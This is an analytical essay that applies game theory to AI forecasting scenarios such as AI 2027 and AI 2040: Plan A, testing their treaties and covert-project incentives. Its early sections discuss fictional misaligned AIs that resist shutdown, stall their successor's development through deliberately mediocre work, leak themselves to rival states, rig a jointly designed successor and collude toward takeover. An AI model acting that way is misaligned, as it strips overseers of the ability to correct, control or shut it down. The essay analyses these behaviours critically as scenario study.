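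The clearest profitable deviation in the published criticisms is for Agent-4 to resist being shut down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, accepts this criticism in his comments on the sequel, where he admits as a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" and says that it would probably have found some way to resist. The deviation threatens only the slowdown ending, because nobody tries to shut Agent-4 down in the race ending.

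Gatlen suggests a different deviation, which would affect the race ending. Like its makers, Agent-4 can't be sure that its successor will share its goals, so it might stall by doing deliberately mediocre work on Agent-5 until it had solved this problem or DeepCent forced it to proceed. Gatlen gives only a 21% chance that Agent-4 would think it had a good enough solution within the month that the story allows, and admits that the figure is intuition. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work on the problem at 60 times human speed, which gives each copy about five years of thinking in that month. If that is enough time, Agent-4 has no reason to stall, so this deviation depends on a technical assumption about how hard the problem is.

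### Could the two AIs enforce their bargain?

The American and Chinese AIs don't trust each other, and each would gain by cheating. They therefore design Consensus-1 together, make chips that can run nothing else, and replace the old chips in both countries at the same pace. *AI 2027* explains that neither would back out halfway, because a side that broke the deal when 30% of its chips were new would have to fight that 30% as well as all of its opponent's machines. Hiding a few old data centres would also be dangerous, because the cheater's own infrastructure would soon be searching for them.

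This works only if Consensus-1 is what both sides agreed to build. Gatlen points out that Agent-5 is more capable than the Chinese AI and could rig the design in ways the Chinese AI wouldn't notice. Because it couldn't check for this, the Chinese AI would want a better deal to cover the risk, perhaps better than Agent-5 would offer.

Gatlen considers a simpler bargain. Suppose a fight would have a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of Agent-5 winning, and a 10% chance of the Chinese AI winning. A lottery that deletes the Chinese AI 80% of the time and Agent-5 20% of the time would double each one's chance of surviving. But no stronger party exists to make the loser delete itself.

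Agent-5 would gain from rigging Consensus-1 if it could get away with it. Whether it could is a technical question about how well a weaker AI can check a stronger one's work. AI 2027 argues that anyone able to make a superintelligence follow a company's rules could make it follow a treaty, and Harms thinks that superintelligences could probably design a fair successor together. Neither argument shows that the weaker AI would spot a dishonest design.

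The slowdown ending deals better with another possible deviation, in which Washington tries to expose DeepCent's AI to Beijing. Safer-4 tells the White House that this AI has offered to betray China. But American diplomats had warned Beijing the month before that its AI was probably misaligned, and had offered a set of tests. The Chinese ran the tests on their own computers, got a clean result and suspected an American trick, so a second warning would have been no more convincing.

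### What the public and other states could do

Buterin argues that in AI 2027's race ending, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Yet in the same world, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors.

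Consensus-1 kills people with engineered diseases that spread unnoticed, so Buterin begins with defenses against those. He estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate warning of infection by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these would reduce the spread about 18-fold, enough to stop even measles. He is similarly hopeful about computer security, because developers with good AI could find the bugs in critical software before releasing it. He wants people to have their own loyal AI assistants to protect them from manipulation.

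These defences don't have to be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, and Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter it from attacking. In the story, Consensus-1 cares so much about succeeding that it is unusually patient, so better defences could well lead it to postpone or drop the attack.

Buterin says his defences need local security forces that Consensus-1 doesn't control, systems it can't hack all at once, and a public it hasn't talked out of defending itself. In the race ending, Consensus-1 has captured governments and the media, and the second-strongest AI has merged into it. Because most people think the AI is safe, they see no reason to pay for protection, so by 2030 they know of no better move.

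Earlier in AI 2027, some actors have a profitable deviation that the plot leaves out. In 2029, before the two superpowers make their deal, the rest of the world watches their arms build-up in horror. A government that trusts neither superpower would gain by installing sensors and running its own AI. Whether this would save anyone depends on how far defence can keep up with attack, which is a technical question. Buterin grants that his case is stronger if superintelligence takes longer to arrive.

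### The 2026 sequel

The AI Futures Project made two main changes in its sequel. First, OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, while DeepCent trails by more than six months. Second, Agent-4 foresees that OpenBrain may shut it down and fights back. It uses its control of the company's cybersecurity to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, joins forces with Agent-4. After the president orders OpenBrain to switch Agent-4 off, Agent-4 publishes itself online and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, begin to use it.

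Close competition makes it easier for Washington to shut down the leading AI, because Elaris's Elara-3 is nearly as good and looks more trustworthy. NeuroMorph has already merged into Elaris, and its shareholders get 40% of the new company, a more believable price than the token payments in *AI 2027*. Here the president uses the Defense Production Act against the leader and sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. OpenBrain doesn't resist, although it has at least as much reason to as the trailing companies had in *AI 2027*.

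Other states also behave more as Hendrycks and colleagues predict. In December 2027 Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. Elara-3 advises the White House to take the threats seriously, because the AIs behind them don't fear retaliation as human leaders do. Those AIs put their chance of a takeover at only 10% and prefer to negotiate. The settlement gives DeepCent's AI 50% of outer space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 and the humans it serves the other 25%.

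The United States has the most obvious incentive to deviate here. It has just regained a narrow lead and has far more computing power, so it might do better to stall the talks until Elara-3 is too strong to threaten. Kokotajlo raises this possibility, writing that America might have kept racing and "won everything", or that there might have been a world war. He finds the sequence of upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the project's tabletop exercises.

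The sequel explains more carefully than *AI 2027* how the bargain holds before Consensus-1 is ready. Its main author writes that each misaligned AI would do best to cooperate until it could seize power alone. Governments therefore shut down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. The economic damage leads some people to discuss leaving the treaty. The author thinks the treaty could plausibly collapse, and chose the version in which it survives largely because that was easier to model. He also tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether he returned to Consensus-1 because the situation leads there or because he couldn't think of anything else.

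## Would the United States and China keep the deal in AI 2040: Plan A?

In *AI 2027* and its sequel, governments make deals only after dangerous AI systems have appeared. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow down before such systems appear. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the American government does what the authors recommend. Other countries have to behave believably, and Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that they try to thwart America whenever they have an incentive to. The scenario therefore tests China's incentives more than America's, although the deal needs both countries to keep it.

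### The terms

The United States and China sign the deal first. Other countries that have major AI programmes or control part of the chip supply chain join later, in return for data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. According to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each government, rather than a world regulator, regulates its own companies and can check what happens in the other countries.

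The deal mainly bans an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very rapidly. Both governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as good as the best human experts. Until then, most progress comes from adding chips, because regulators hold back new algorithms.

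Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments can control where new ones go. Most existing chips sit in data centres too big to hide, and many of the others can be traced through sales records. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. The chips then move to licensed data centres, where each side uses auditors and equipment to monitor the other's work. 80,000 Hours estimates that the equipment would initially cost several billion dollars, plus 0.1–1% on the price of each new data centre.

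Companies have to publish how they train their AI, including the architectures and the techniques for preventing misalignment. They don't publish the trained models, and customers' conversations are supposed to stay private.

If the deal breaks down, each side destroys the computers the other has built under the deal. This is why the new American data centres are in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the Chinese ones are in Canada. The chips also stop working if the rival government stops sending them coded "continue" messages. AI 2040: Plan A calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction. Each country keeps a reserve of chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal.

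Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. AI 2040: Plan A includes the extra decade so that huge numbers of expert-level AIs can work on alignment. Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer. Arms agreements tend to break down; tensions over Ukraine, for example, led to the suspension of New START in 2023. A covert project might succeed after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, inspectors could not find every machine that matters. The pause can continue, however, if nobody has solved alignment by 2040.

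### The authors' own odds

AI 2040: Plan A describes a plan that its authors don't expect governments to adopt. 80,000 Hours reports that they give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, while Friedman reports individual estimates of 3–15%. These are personal judgements. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan, but defends it as the least bad one he knows.

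Friedman also reports that the project's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. The figure appears to come from a supplement on how the deal might decline. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author referred a reader to that supplement for "my probabilistic estimates", which suggests the figure is a forecaster's judgement rather than the solution of a game. A constant risk would be about 6% a year. The deal begins around 2030, so the estimate implies only about even odds that it stays in good shape for as long as the scenario depends on it.

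AI 2040: Plan A includes a branch in which China tries a covert project, and it estimates that the project has less than a 10% chance of succeeding. To succeed, the project has to stay hidden and also make progress fast enough. If each had a 30% chance and they were independent, the project would succeed 9% of the time.

The argument about speed depends on how much computing power the covert project has. The AI Futures Project assumes that it has the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and half goes to AI research, so the rest of the world has 200 times as much computing power for research as the project. One reader calculated that the project would not reach superintelligence until about 2044, and asked why it needed more than ten years for work that an open race would finish in one. An author replied that computing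 power is a key driver of progress. He also thought that inspectors would very probably find a project of that size, and that by 2040 lie detectors and better auditing would make everyone confident that none existed.

The answer could change if the hidden stock of chips were larger. If one project held all of the 1.5% of the world's chips that inspectors might miss, it would have the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, six times what Plan A assumes.

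### Would China sign and then cheat?

Signing the deal is enough to slow America, so China would cheat only if the advantage it might gain from a covert project were worth the risk. Fear might stop both sides from cheating. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal wouldn't want a secret AI project. Another replied that frightened governments would agree on a lower ceiling, and each would still gain an advantage by going above it. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Fear removes the temptation only if a government thinks that going even slightly over the ceiling would probably end in disaster for itself.

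AI 2040: Plan A relies more on making a small hidden stock of chips nearly worthless. Because the declared data centres keep growing, a covert project falls further behind the legal ones. One author compared this with a total shutdown of AI, in which 100,000 hidden chips might give their owner a real strategic advantage because nobody else would be making progress. But the same growth also gives the two governments many more chips to misuse if they break the deal.

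### A sprint with the declared chips

Tom Davidson makes this objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. Under the deal, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

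A defector could also improve its software immediately by using all the algorithms that regulators had forbidden, since companies must publish new algorithms even when they can't use them. Davidson thinks a single project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage. A government that suspects its rival of planning this has a reason to do it first.

AI 2040: Plan A addresses this problem with mutually assured compute destruction. The threat works only if the other side notices the sprint, can destroy the data centres in time and is willing to do so. Davidson doubts all three. A delay of a few days could be too long, because the defector could copy its AI and research elsewhere before losing the data centres. It could also prepare troops to defend them, or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in the chips. A third power would make the arrangement even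 harder to sustain. If some of Europe's data centres were within America's reach and the rest within China's, neither country could stop Europe by itself, and Europe and China could break the deal together.

Davidson worries most about whether anyone would carry out the threat. Suppose the United States starts a sprint in 2040 and China finds out. China could destroy the American data centres, in which case America would destroy China's, or it could race too, and both would keep their data centres. By then the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. If both sides lose everything except their stored chips, China goes from having about half as much computing power as America to about a tenth. The Americans would also be ahead in research. Retaliation could therefore make China more likely to lose the race.

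Chip factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, because otherwise the defector could quickly rebuild. By that stage, these factories and robots make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

China's threat to retaliate isn't credible if carrying it out would leave China worse off. To make it credible, China would have to regard an uncontrolled intelligence explosion as worse than economic ruin. Fear of losing to America wouldn't be enough, since retaliation might not prevent that. Leaders in both countries would have to hold that view of an intelligence explosion for a decade, even after a change of American president.

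Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation a defector would most hope for, but it would make a false alarm more dangerous. Friedman already worries that data centres this exposed would invite a pre-emptive strike or be destroyed hastily after a false alarm.

Another solution is to reverse the plan, freezing the number of chips and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Davidson leans towards starting this way because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The drawback is that better algorithms leak more easily to covert projects. A reader of Forethought's essay adds that software progress is harder to predict and govern. When another reader made a similar proposal, one of the scenario's authors ranked it among about five plans that compete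 with theirs.

### Disputes without a procedure

The blogger 1a3orn objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the agreement has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In a 2031 episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi accepts a ban if America does too. More generally, countries ban whatever a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, considers unsafe.

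1a3orn argues that governments sign agreements to limit this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. Before letting a rival cripple its economy, a government would want to know what happens between the first complaint and the destruction of the data centres. The deal lacks such a procedure, and agreeing on one may be hard, since a rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote.

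The authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better system. They think publishing research and threatening to destroy data centres would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. 1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing, because the danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain while the power the deal gives a rival is definite. A government could also use that power for another purpose. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres.

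The vague rules also leave room for small violations. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company publishing too little about a new technique that makes its AI slightly smarter. An American agency of 200 people, busy with many other complaints, is slow to notice. By the time it raises the matter, European and American companies have copied the technique, and no president wants a crisis over it. The reader expects the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules to gain an advantage. The threat to destroy data centres doesn't deter this profitable deviation, because nobody would destroy most of an economy over one incomplete paper.

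The two governments could also weaken the deal together. A commenter on 1a3orn's post argues that any plan for spreading power has a close variant that keeps power with whoever carries it out. The United States and China could drop the protections for customers' privacy and watch everything people do with AI. Both governments might prefer this, in which case neither would punish the other for it. The authors had already granted that such a change could happen, but pointed out that the other proposed plans have the same weakness. They argue that theirs at least leaves advanced AI with more companies in more countries and lets the public see how it works.

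### Would either country sign?

AI 2040: Plan A predicts that China would sign because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control. The deal would expose sensitive research, constrain the military and weaken the Communist Party's control. Under the audit's rule for coalitions, the Party's leaders need a separate entry from the country's. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly argued that the deal would make ordinary Chinese people richer but the leadership less powerful. Someone answered that losing to an American superintelligence would put those leaders in greater danger, which is a good reason to sign if they expect to lose.

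1a3orn puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else. If China expects to keep rising, it might see no need for such an invasive treaty. The authors conceded that this expectation would weaken their argument about China, but added that it would give the United States more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind has more to gain from one.

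This reply shows that the timing is difficult, because each country wants the deal most when the other wants it least. Friedman argues that Washington would probably reject the terms likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. Davidson, who is sympathetic to the plan, also worries that it would leave China much better placed to win if the deal collapsed. Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports a similar argument from other critics, who think that China would accept equality but not a permanent American lead, and that America would insist on that lead. He agrees that there might then be no terms acceptable to both, but points out that many deals looked impossible until a crisis made them urgent, and that the gains from this one could be very large.

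Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China, and that he now thinks serious American regulation should come first. He expects such regulation to slow China as well, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American progress. It could also make the American offer more believable. But China would then get part of the slowdown without signing, which would weaken one of its reasons to sign.

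### An algorithm that needs few chips

Most of the plan's defences assume that building a powerful AI takes a large number of chips. In the same discussion under the announcement, a reader proposed keeping advanced research secret, with Chinese officials always present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter asked what would happen if researchers then found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would know the method, and each could use it without the other finding out. The deal would survive only if each government feared misaligned AI enough not to build a superintelligence, even though its rival could secretly build one.

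The commenter was criticising the secrecy proposal, but Plan A is exposed to the same problem. If a company published such a method under the deal, every government would have it, and so would anyone with enough chips.

A reply in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that big improvements that work with far less computing power have been rare, and questions whether Plan A would make them more likely. One possible reason it would is that the plan has billions of expert-level AIs working on alignment by the late 2030s. The AI Futures Project accepts that solving alignment will probably produce some better algorithms as a side effect. It hopes that companies will spend less on new algorithms if they have to give them away. But a podcast host who interviewed Romeo Dean, a co-author of the plan, says Dean conceded that slowing this research will depend mostly on regulators.

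### Which objections could verification answer?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, finds that governments could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that, according to the plan's own supplement on transparency, a defector could still hide research inside the traffic that inspectors monitor.

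| Objection | What it shows | Would good verification answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| China signs and cheats to slow America | A reason to sign; cheating pays only if the prize is large enough | Mostly, because a covert project would be easier to find |
| A defector sprints with declared chips | A profitable deviation if the rival would not retaliate | Partly; it gives an earlier warning but no reason to retaliate |
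| Companies and countries bend the rules gradually | A profitable deviation | Partly; inspectors might notice, but the punishment is too drastic to use |
| Both governments drop the privacy rules | A profitable deviation for the two together | No, because neither would object |
| The deal has no procedure for disputes | A reason not to sign | No |
| China prefers a sovereign AI industry, or no terms suit both sides | A reason not to sign | No; closer inspection could make signing harder |
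| An efficient algorithm needs few chips | A profitable deviation if such an algorithm exists | No, because counting chips would no longer reveal the danger |

The sprint does the most damage to the intended outcome. "AI 2040: Plan A" can make a covert project unattractive by letting declared computing power grow, but that growth also increases the reward for breaking the deal openly. Once a sprint begins, the outcome depends on whether a frightened government would wreck its own economy to stop it. Tabletop games that start from a similar deal can at least put players in that government's position.

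## Writing a scenario as a game and searching for profitable deviations

An audit in prose can list what China would gain from a successful covert project, what it would lose if inspectors found the project, and how much it values its deal with the United States, but it provides no way to weigh these against one another. To write the scenario as a formal game, an analyst must assign each one a value, and can then calculate which choices are best responses.

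### From a story to a game tree

In an invented story, State A and State B have signed a treaty that pauses AI development. Ministers in State A secretly discuss a covert project and decide against it. Inspectors visit and find nothing, and the pause holds.

The analyst first chooses the players. A and B qualify because each makes a choice that could change the ending. Inspectors who always report what they find make no such choice, so the analyst treats their success as chance, though an inspector who might take a bribe would have to be a player.

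Next the analyst draws the decisions as a branching tree. It starts with A's choice between complying and running a covert project. The covert branch leads to a chance event with three results: the project wins the race in secret, the inspectors catch it, or it fails without anyone noticing. If the inspectors catch it, B decides whether to start racing or keep its pause. B never faces this decision in the story, but the tree has to include it because A's choice depends on what B would do.

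The analyst then marks what each player knows. When the inspectors report nothing, B can't tell whether A has complied or has a project they missed. Game theorists group points in the game that B can't tell apart into an "information set" and require B to make the same choice at all of them. A plot in which B leaves the treaty just as A begins to cheat, with no leak to alert B, breaks this rule.

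Every branch ends in a payoff for each player. Building the payoffs from parts lets a critic dispute a specific assumption, such as the risk of catastrophe, instead of the total. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses only two parts. A state that defects first becomes more likely to win the race, but both sides lose the agreement's protection from catastrophe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a US-China pause, multiplies what a country would have if it survived by its chance of surviving, then subtracts its costs. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth 4. Under a mutual pause the two share control, the risk of catastrophe is 10% and the pause costs 0.2, so each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the risk is 40%, the cost is 0.8 and each gets 1.0.

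The payoffs should reflect what leaders believe, even when those beliefs are wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller argues that a state may attack because it fears that its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, whether or not the weapon is possible. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that checking compliance with limits on AI would require intrusive monitoring of military and economic secrets. The analyst should therefore subtract the harm from exposing those secrets from the value of a treaty.

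Software can do some of this work. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) used language models to turn written descriptions of games into game trees for Gambit, a program that computes equilibria. But scenarios rarely state their payoffs, so the analyst still has to supply them.

### Changing one choice at a time

A strategy specifies a choice at every decision point, so the number of strategies grows very fast as decision points are added. Game Theory 101's *The One-Shot Deviation Principle* gives the example of a game with 16 yes-or-no decisions, which can be combined in 65,536 ways. Testing one strategy therefore seems to require checking 65,535 alternatives.

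The one-shot deviation principle reduces the search for profitable deviations to one check per decision. The players' strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when no player, at any decision point, could do better by choosing differently there and following the original plan everywhere else.

Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, works backwards to prove that if a state can't gain by changing any one choice, it can't gain by changing several. Suppose the state plans several changes. When it reaches the last one, changing that choice alone doesn't help, so it can go back to its original choice there and lose nothing. The same is then true of the change before it, and so on until the state is back to its original plan and no worse off.

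One of the principle's two conditions is that payoffs in the distant future make almost no difference today. This holds for any game that ends after a fixed number of moves, and for endless games in which players discount the future at a steady rate. Without this condition, checking single changes can miss a better plan. Suppose an actor wins a prize only by working every year forever, and plans never to work. Working for a single year earns nothing, so no single change helps, but working forever would win the prize.

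The other condition is that players see one another's past moves, which a covert project violates. Manea notes that versions of the principle exist for hidden actions, but the analyst must also specify what each player believes about the moves it can't see.

An auditor who checks only the decisions in the plot can miss a profitable deviation. Suppose complying with a treaty is worth 40 to a state. Building a secret chip factory costs 5, and using it would bring the state 60 instead of 40. In the story, the state never builds the factory. Building the factory but leaving it idle would give the state 35, and the state can't use a factory it hasn't built. Neither change is profitable alone, but together they give the state 55. The principle catches this because it also requires a check at the point where the factory already exists, which the story never reaches. There, using the factory is worth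 20 more than leaving it idle.

### When a covert project pays

The treaty between State A and State B can now have numbers, all of them invented. Complying is worth V to State A. A covert project wins with probability s, which is worth W. Inspectors catch it with probability d, which leads to an open race worth R. Otherwise it fizzles unseen, and A keeps the benefits of the treaty minus the project's cost, c. A therefore complies if

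`V ≥ sW + dR + (1 − s − d)(V − c)`

V appears on both sides because an unsuccessful, undetected cheat still enjoys the treaty. Solving for V gives the break-even value:

`V* = [sW + dR − c(1 − s − d)] / (s + d)`

A complies if the treaty is worth at least V* to it. Suppose winning is worth 100, a race is worth 30, and the project costs 2.

| | Chance of winning (s) | Chance of being caught (d) | Break-even value (V*) |
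|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 0.08 | 0.60 | 37 |
| **More effective project** | 0.25 | 0.60 | 50 |
| **Weaker inspections** | 0.08 | 0.20 | 45 |

In the starting case, a state that values the treaty at between 30 and 37 prefers the treaty to a race, so it signs, but then it cheats. Evidence that China has good reason to sign therefore doesn't show that it would comply, so an auditor has to test signing and complying separately.

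The project's cost hardly matters here. If it were zero, the formula would reduce to `V* = R + (W − R) × s/(s + d)`, which depends on how the chance of winning compares with the chance of being caught. A low chance of winning is therefore not enough to deter cheating. With an 8% chance of winning and only a 1% chance of being caught, V* is 72, because the project would usually fail with almost no loss. To show that cheating isn't worthwhile, the AI Futures Project needs both its estimate that a covert project has less than a 10% chance of success and its claim that inspectors would very probably find the project.

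The calculation also assumes that B will race once it learns of the project. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that verification, unlike a binding commitment, doesn't change the payoffs of the game. Inspections deter A only because B can act on what they find. If B always ignored the inspectors' report, being caught would be no worse for A than fizzling out, and V* would rise from 37 to 77. B has a good reason to race if A continues the project. But if A apologises and dismantles it, B may prefer to restore the pause, and A may count on that when it decides to cheat.

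The auditor can use V* without knowing exactly what the treaty is worth to A. If the scenario makes the treaty look barely better than a race, the author needs to raise the treaty's value, for instance by giving A a larger share of the benefits, or lower the break-even point, V*. For example, if harsher consequences made being caught worth 20 to A instead of 30, V* would fall to about 28.

### Cheating in a treaty that renews every year

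A covert project is a single gamble, but a long treaty gives each side many chances to cheat, and the fear of losing future cooperation can keep both from doing so. In the pause-or-race game, a state gets T = 5 by racing while the other pauses, M = 3 from a mutual pause and P = 1 from a mutual race. Textbooks usually write M as R, but here R already stands for the value of a race after a project is caught.

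Suppose the two states play this game every year. Both pause until one of them races, after which both race forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of receiving 1 next year. A state that keeps pausing gets M every year, worth M/(1 − δ) in total. A state that races gets T this year and P in every later year, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Pausing is at least as good when

`δ ≥ (T − M) / (T − P)`

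For these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so the pause holds if each state values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. The threat is also credible, because racing is the best response to a rival that will race forever.

A δ of one half is harder for a government to reach than it sounds, because δ also includes the chance that the treaty survives long enough to deliver its benefits. A president who discounts next year's benefits by 10% and sees a 40% chance that a successor will scrap the treaty has a δ of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

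Two likely features of an AI race make the condition harder to meet. If a cheat enjoys two years of racing alone before the other side notices, δ² has to be at least 0.5, so δ has to be at least 0.71. The cheat may also win for good. Suppose that a year of racing alone has a probability w of giving it a permanent lead, worth T in every later year. The condition becomes

`δ ≥ (T − M) / [(1 − w)(T − P)]`

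The threshold rises to 0.67 if w is 0.25 and to 1 if w is 0.5, and no state that discounts the future can meet a threshold of 1. Repetition supports a pause only to the extent that the victim of cheating can still retaliate, so an author who relies on repetition can't also claim that a short lead would be decisive.

### A published game of the Plan A pause

Gan asks whether a pause like the one in *AI 2040: Plan A* would survive such a test. In the game, a leader and a follower six months behind can each keep the pause or secretly advance. A side gets 3.2 if it advances and the other doesn't respond in time, 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if they race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances.

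A country that cheats gets 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and 3.2 if not, compared with 2.5 for complying. Cheating has no expected advantage once the chance of being caught reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. The discount factor in the repeated game has the same threshold. Deterrence can therefore work even with inspectors who would miss most cheating, since a country that cheated at this threshold would succeed about 68% of the time.

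Cheating becomes harder to deter as the pause goes on. If the follower started a secret project when the pause began, it would need 12 months to overtake the halted leader. Because both countries keep adding chips, a project started 24 months into the pause would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors would have less time to find it, so they would have to search harder, which costs more. Under Gan's assumptions, both countries will pay enough to deter cheating only until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, they would do so until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, they would never agree.

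*AI 2040: Plan A* needs its pause to last five years, from 2035 to 2040, so these dates seem to be a problem for it. But Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, while in Plan A it doubles only about once a year between 2033 and 2040, which would make the dates later. Gan's example also freezes AI when it can automate programming, an earlier stage than Plan A's ceiling. Gan admits that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and calls the dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

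An author who makes a race more frightening to explain why countries sign an agreement may weaken their reason to comply with it. This result doesn't depend on getting the dates right. The 40% risk of catastrophe from racing is lower than the scenario implies, and when Gan uses the risks that follow from the scenario, it rises to 80%. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than start racing, so its threat to respond is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research has made a race more survivable.

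### Using rankings instead of numbers

Analysts often have no good way to measure payoffs. It is much easier to argue that China prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race than to say by how much. The Graph Model for Conflict Resolution, which Marc Kilgour, Keith Hipel and Liping Fang introduced in the 1980s, needs only each player's ranking of the outcomes. *The Graph Model for Conflicts as a Negotiation Support Tool* (Kilgour, Hipel and Fang, 1992) applied it to a trade dispute over Canadian softwood lumber.

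The analyst lists each actor's options as yes-or-no choices. Every combination of answers is a possible state of the conflict. *Decision Support System for Conflict Resolution in Construction* (Kassab, Hipel and Hegazy, 2006) models a builder who had left a $450,000 item out of the winning bid for a $6 million project. The builder and the owner had seven options between them, which gives 128 states. Many made no sense, such as the builder declaring bankruptcy after the owner had offered full payment, and removing them left 14. Software then used each side's ranking of the remaining states to test them for stability.

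The "graph" is a map of the states, with arrows for the moves an actor can make alone. The pause-or-race game has four states, which each actor ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| State | A's ranking | B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 3 | 3 |
| **A races, B pauses** | 4 | 1 |
| **A pauses, B races** | 1 | 4 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 2 |

Kato (2026), in *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, gives the formal definitions. A unilateral improvement is a move by an actor to a state it prefers. A state is Nash stable for an actor if the actor has no unilateral improvement from it. A state is sequentially stable for an actor if the other actors could respond to each such improvement with improvements of their own that leave the first actor no better off than where it started. A state is an equilibrium if it is stable for every actor.

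Mutual pause is sequentially stable but not Nash stable. It fails the Nash test because A can race and move from a state it ranks 3 to one it ranks 4, its best. But this leaves B in its worst state, and B can improve by racing too, which takes A down to 2. A looks ahead, sees that it would end up worse off, and keeps pausing. The same is true of B, so mutual pause is an equilibrium under sequential stability.

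In the game where B moves second and both states race, there is no existing pause for A to protect, and B would race whatever A did. In this game, both states are already pausing, and each can respond if the other stops. Sequential stability is therefore useful for judging whether an existing treaty would last, but it doesn't explain how the treaty began. Mutual racing is stable under both definitions, and the two states can switch to a mutual pause only by moving together.

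The definition also assumes that B can reply in time. If A's project would win before B noticed it, the analyst has to remove B's reply from the graph, and mutual pause is no longer stable.

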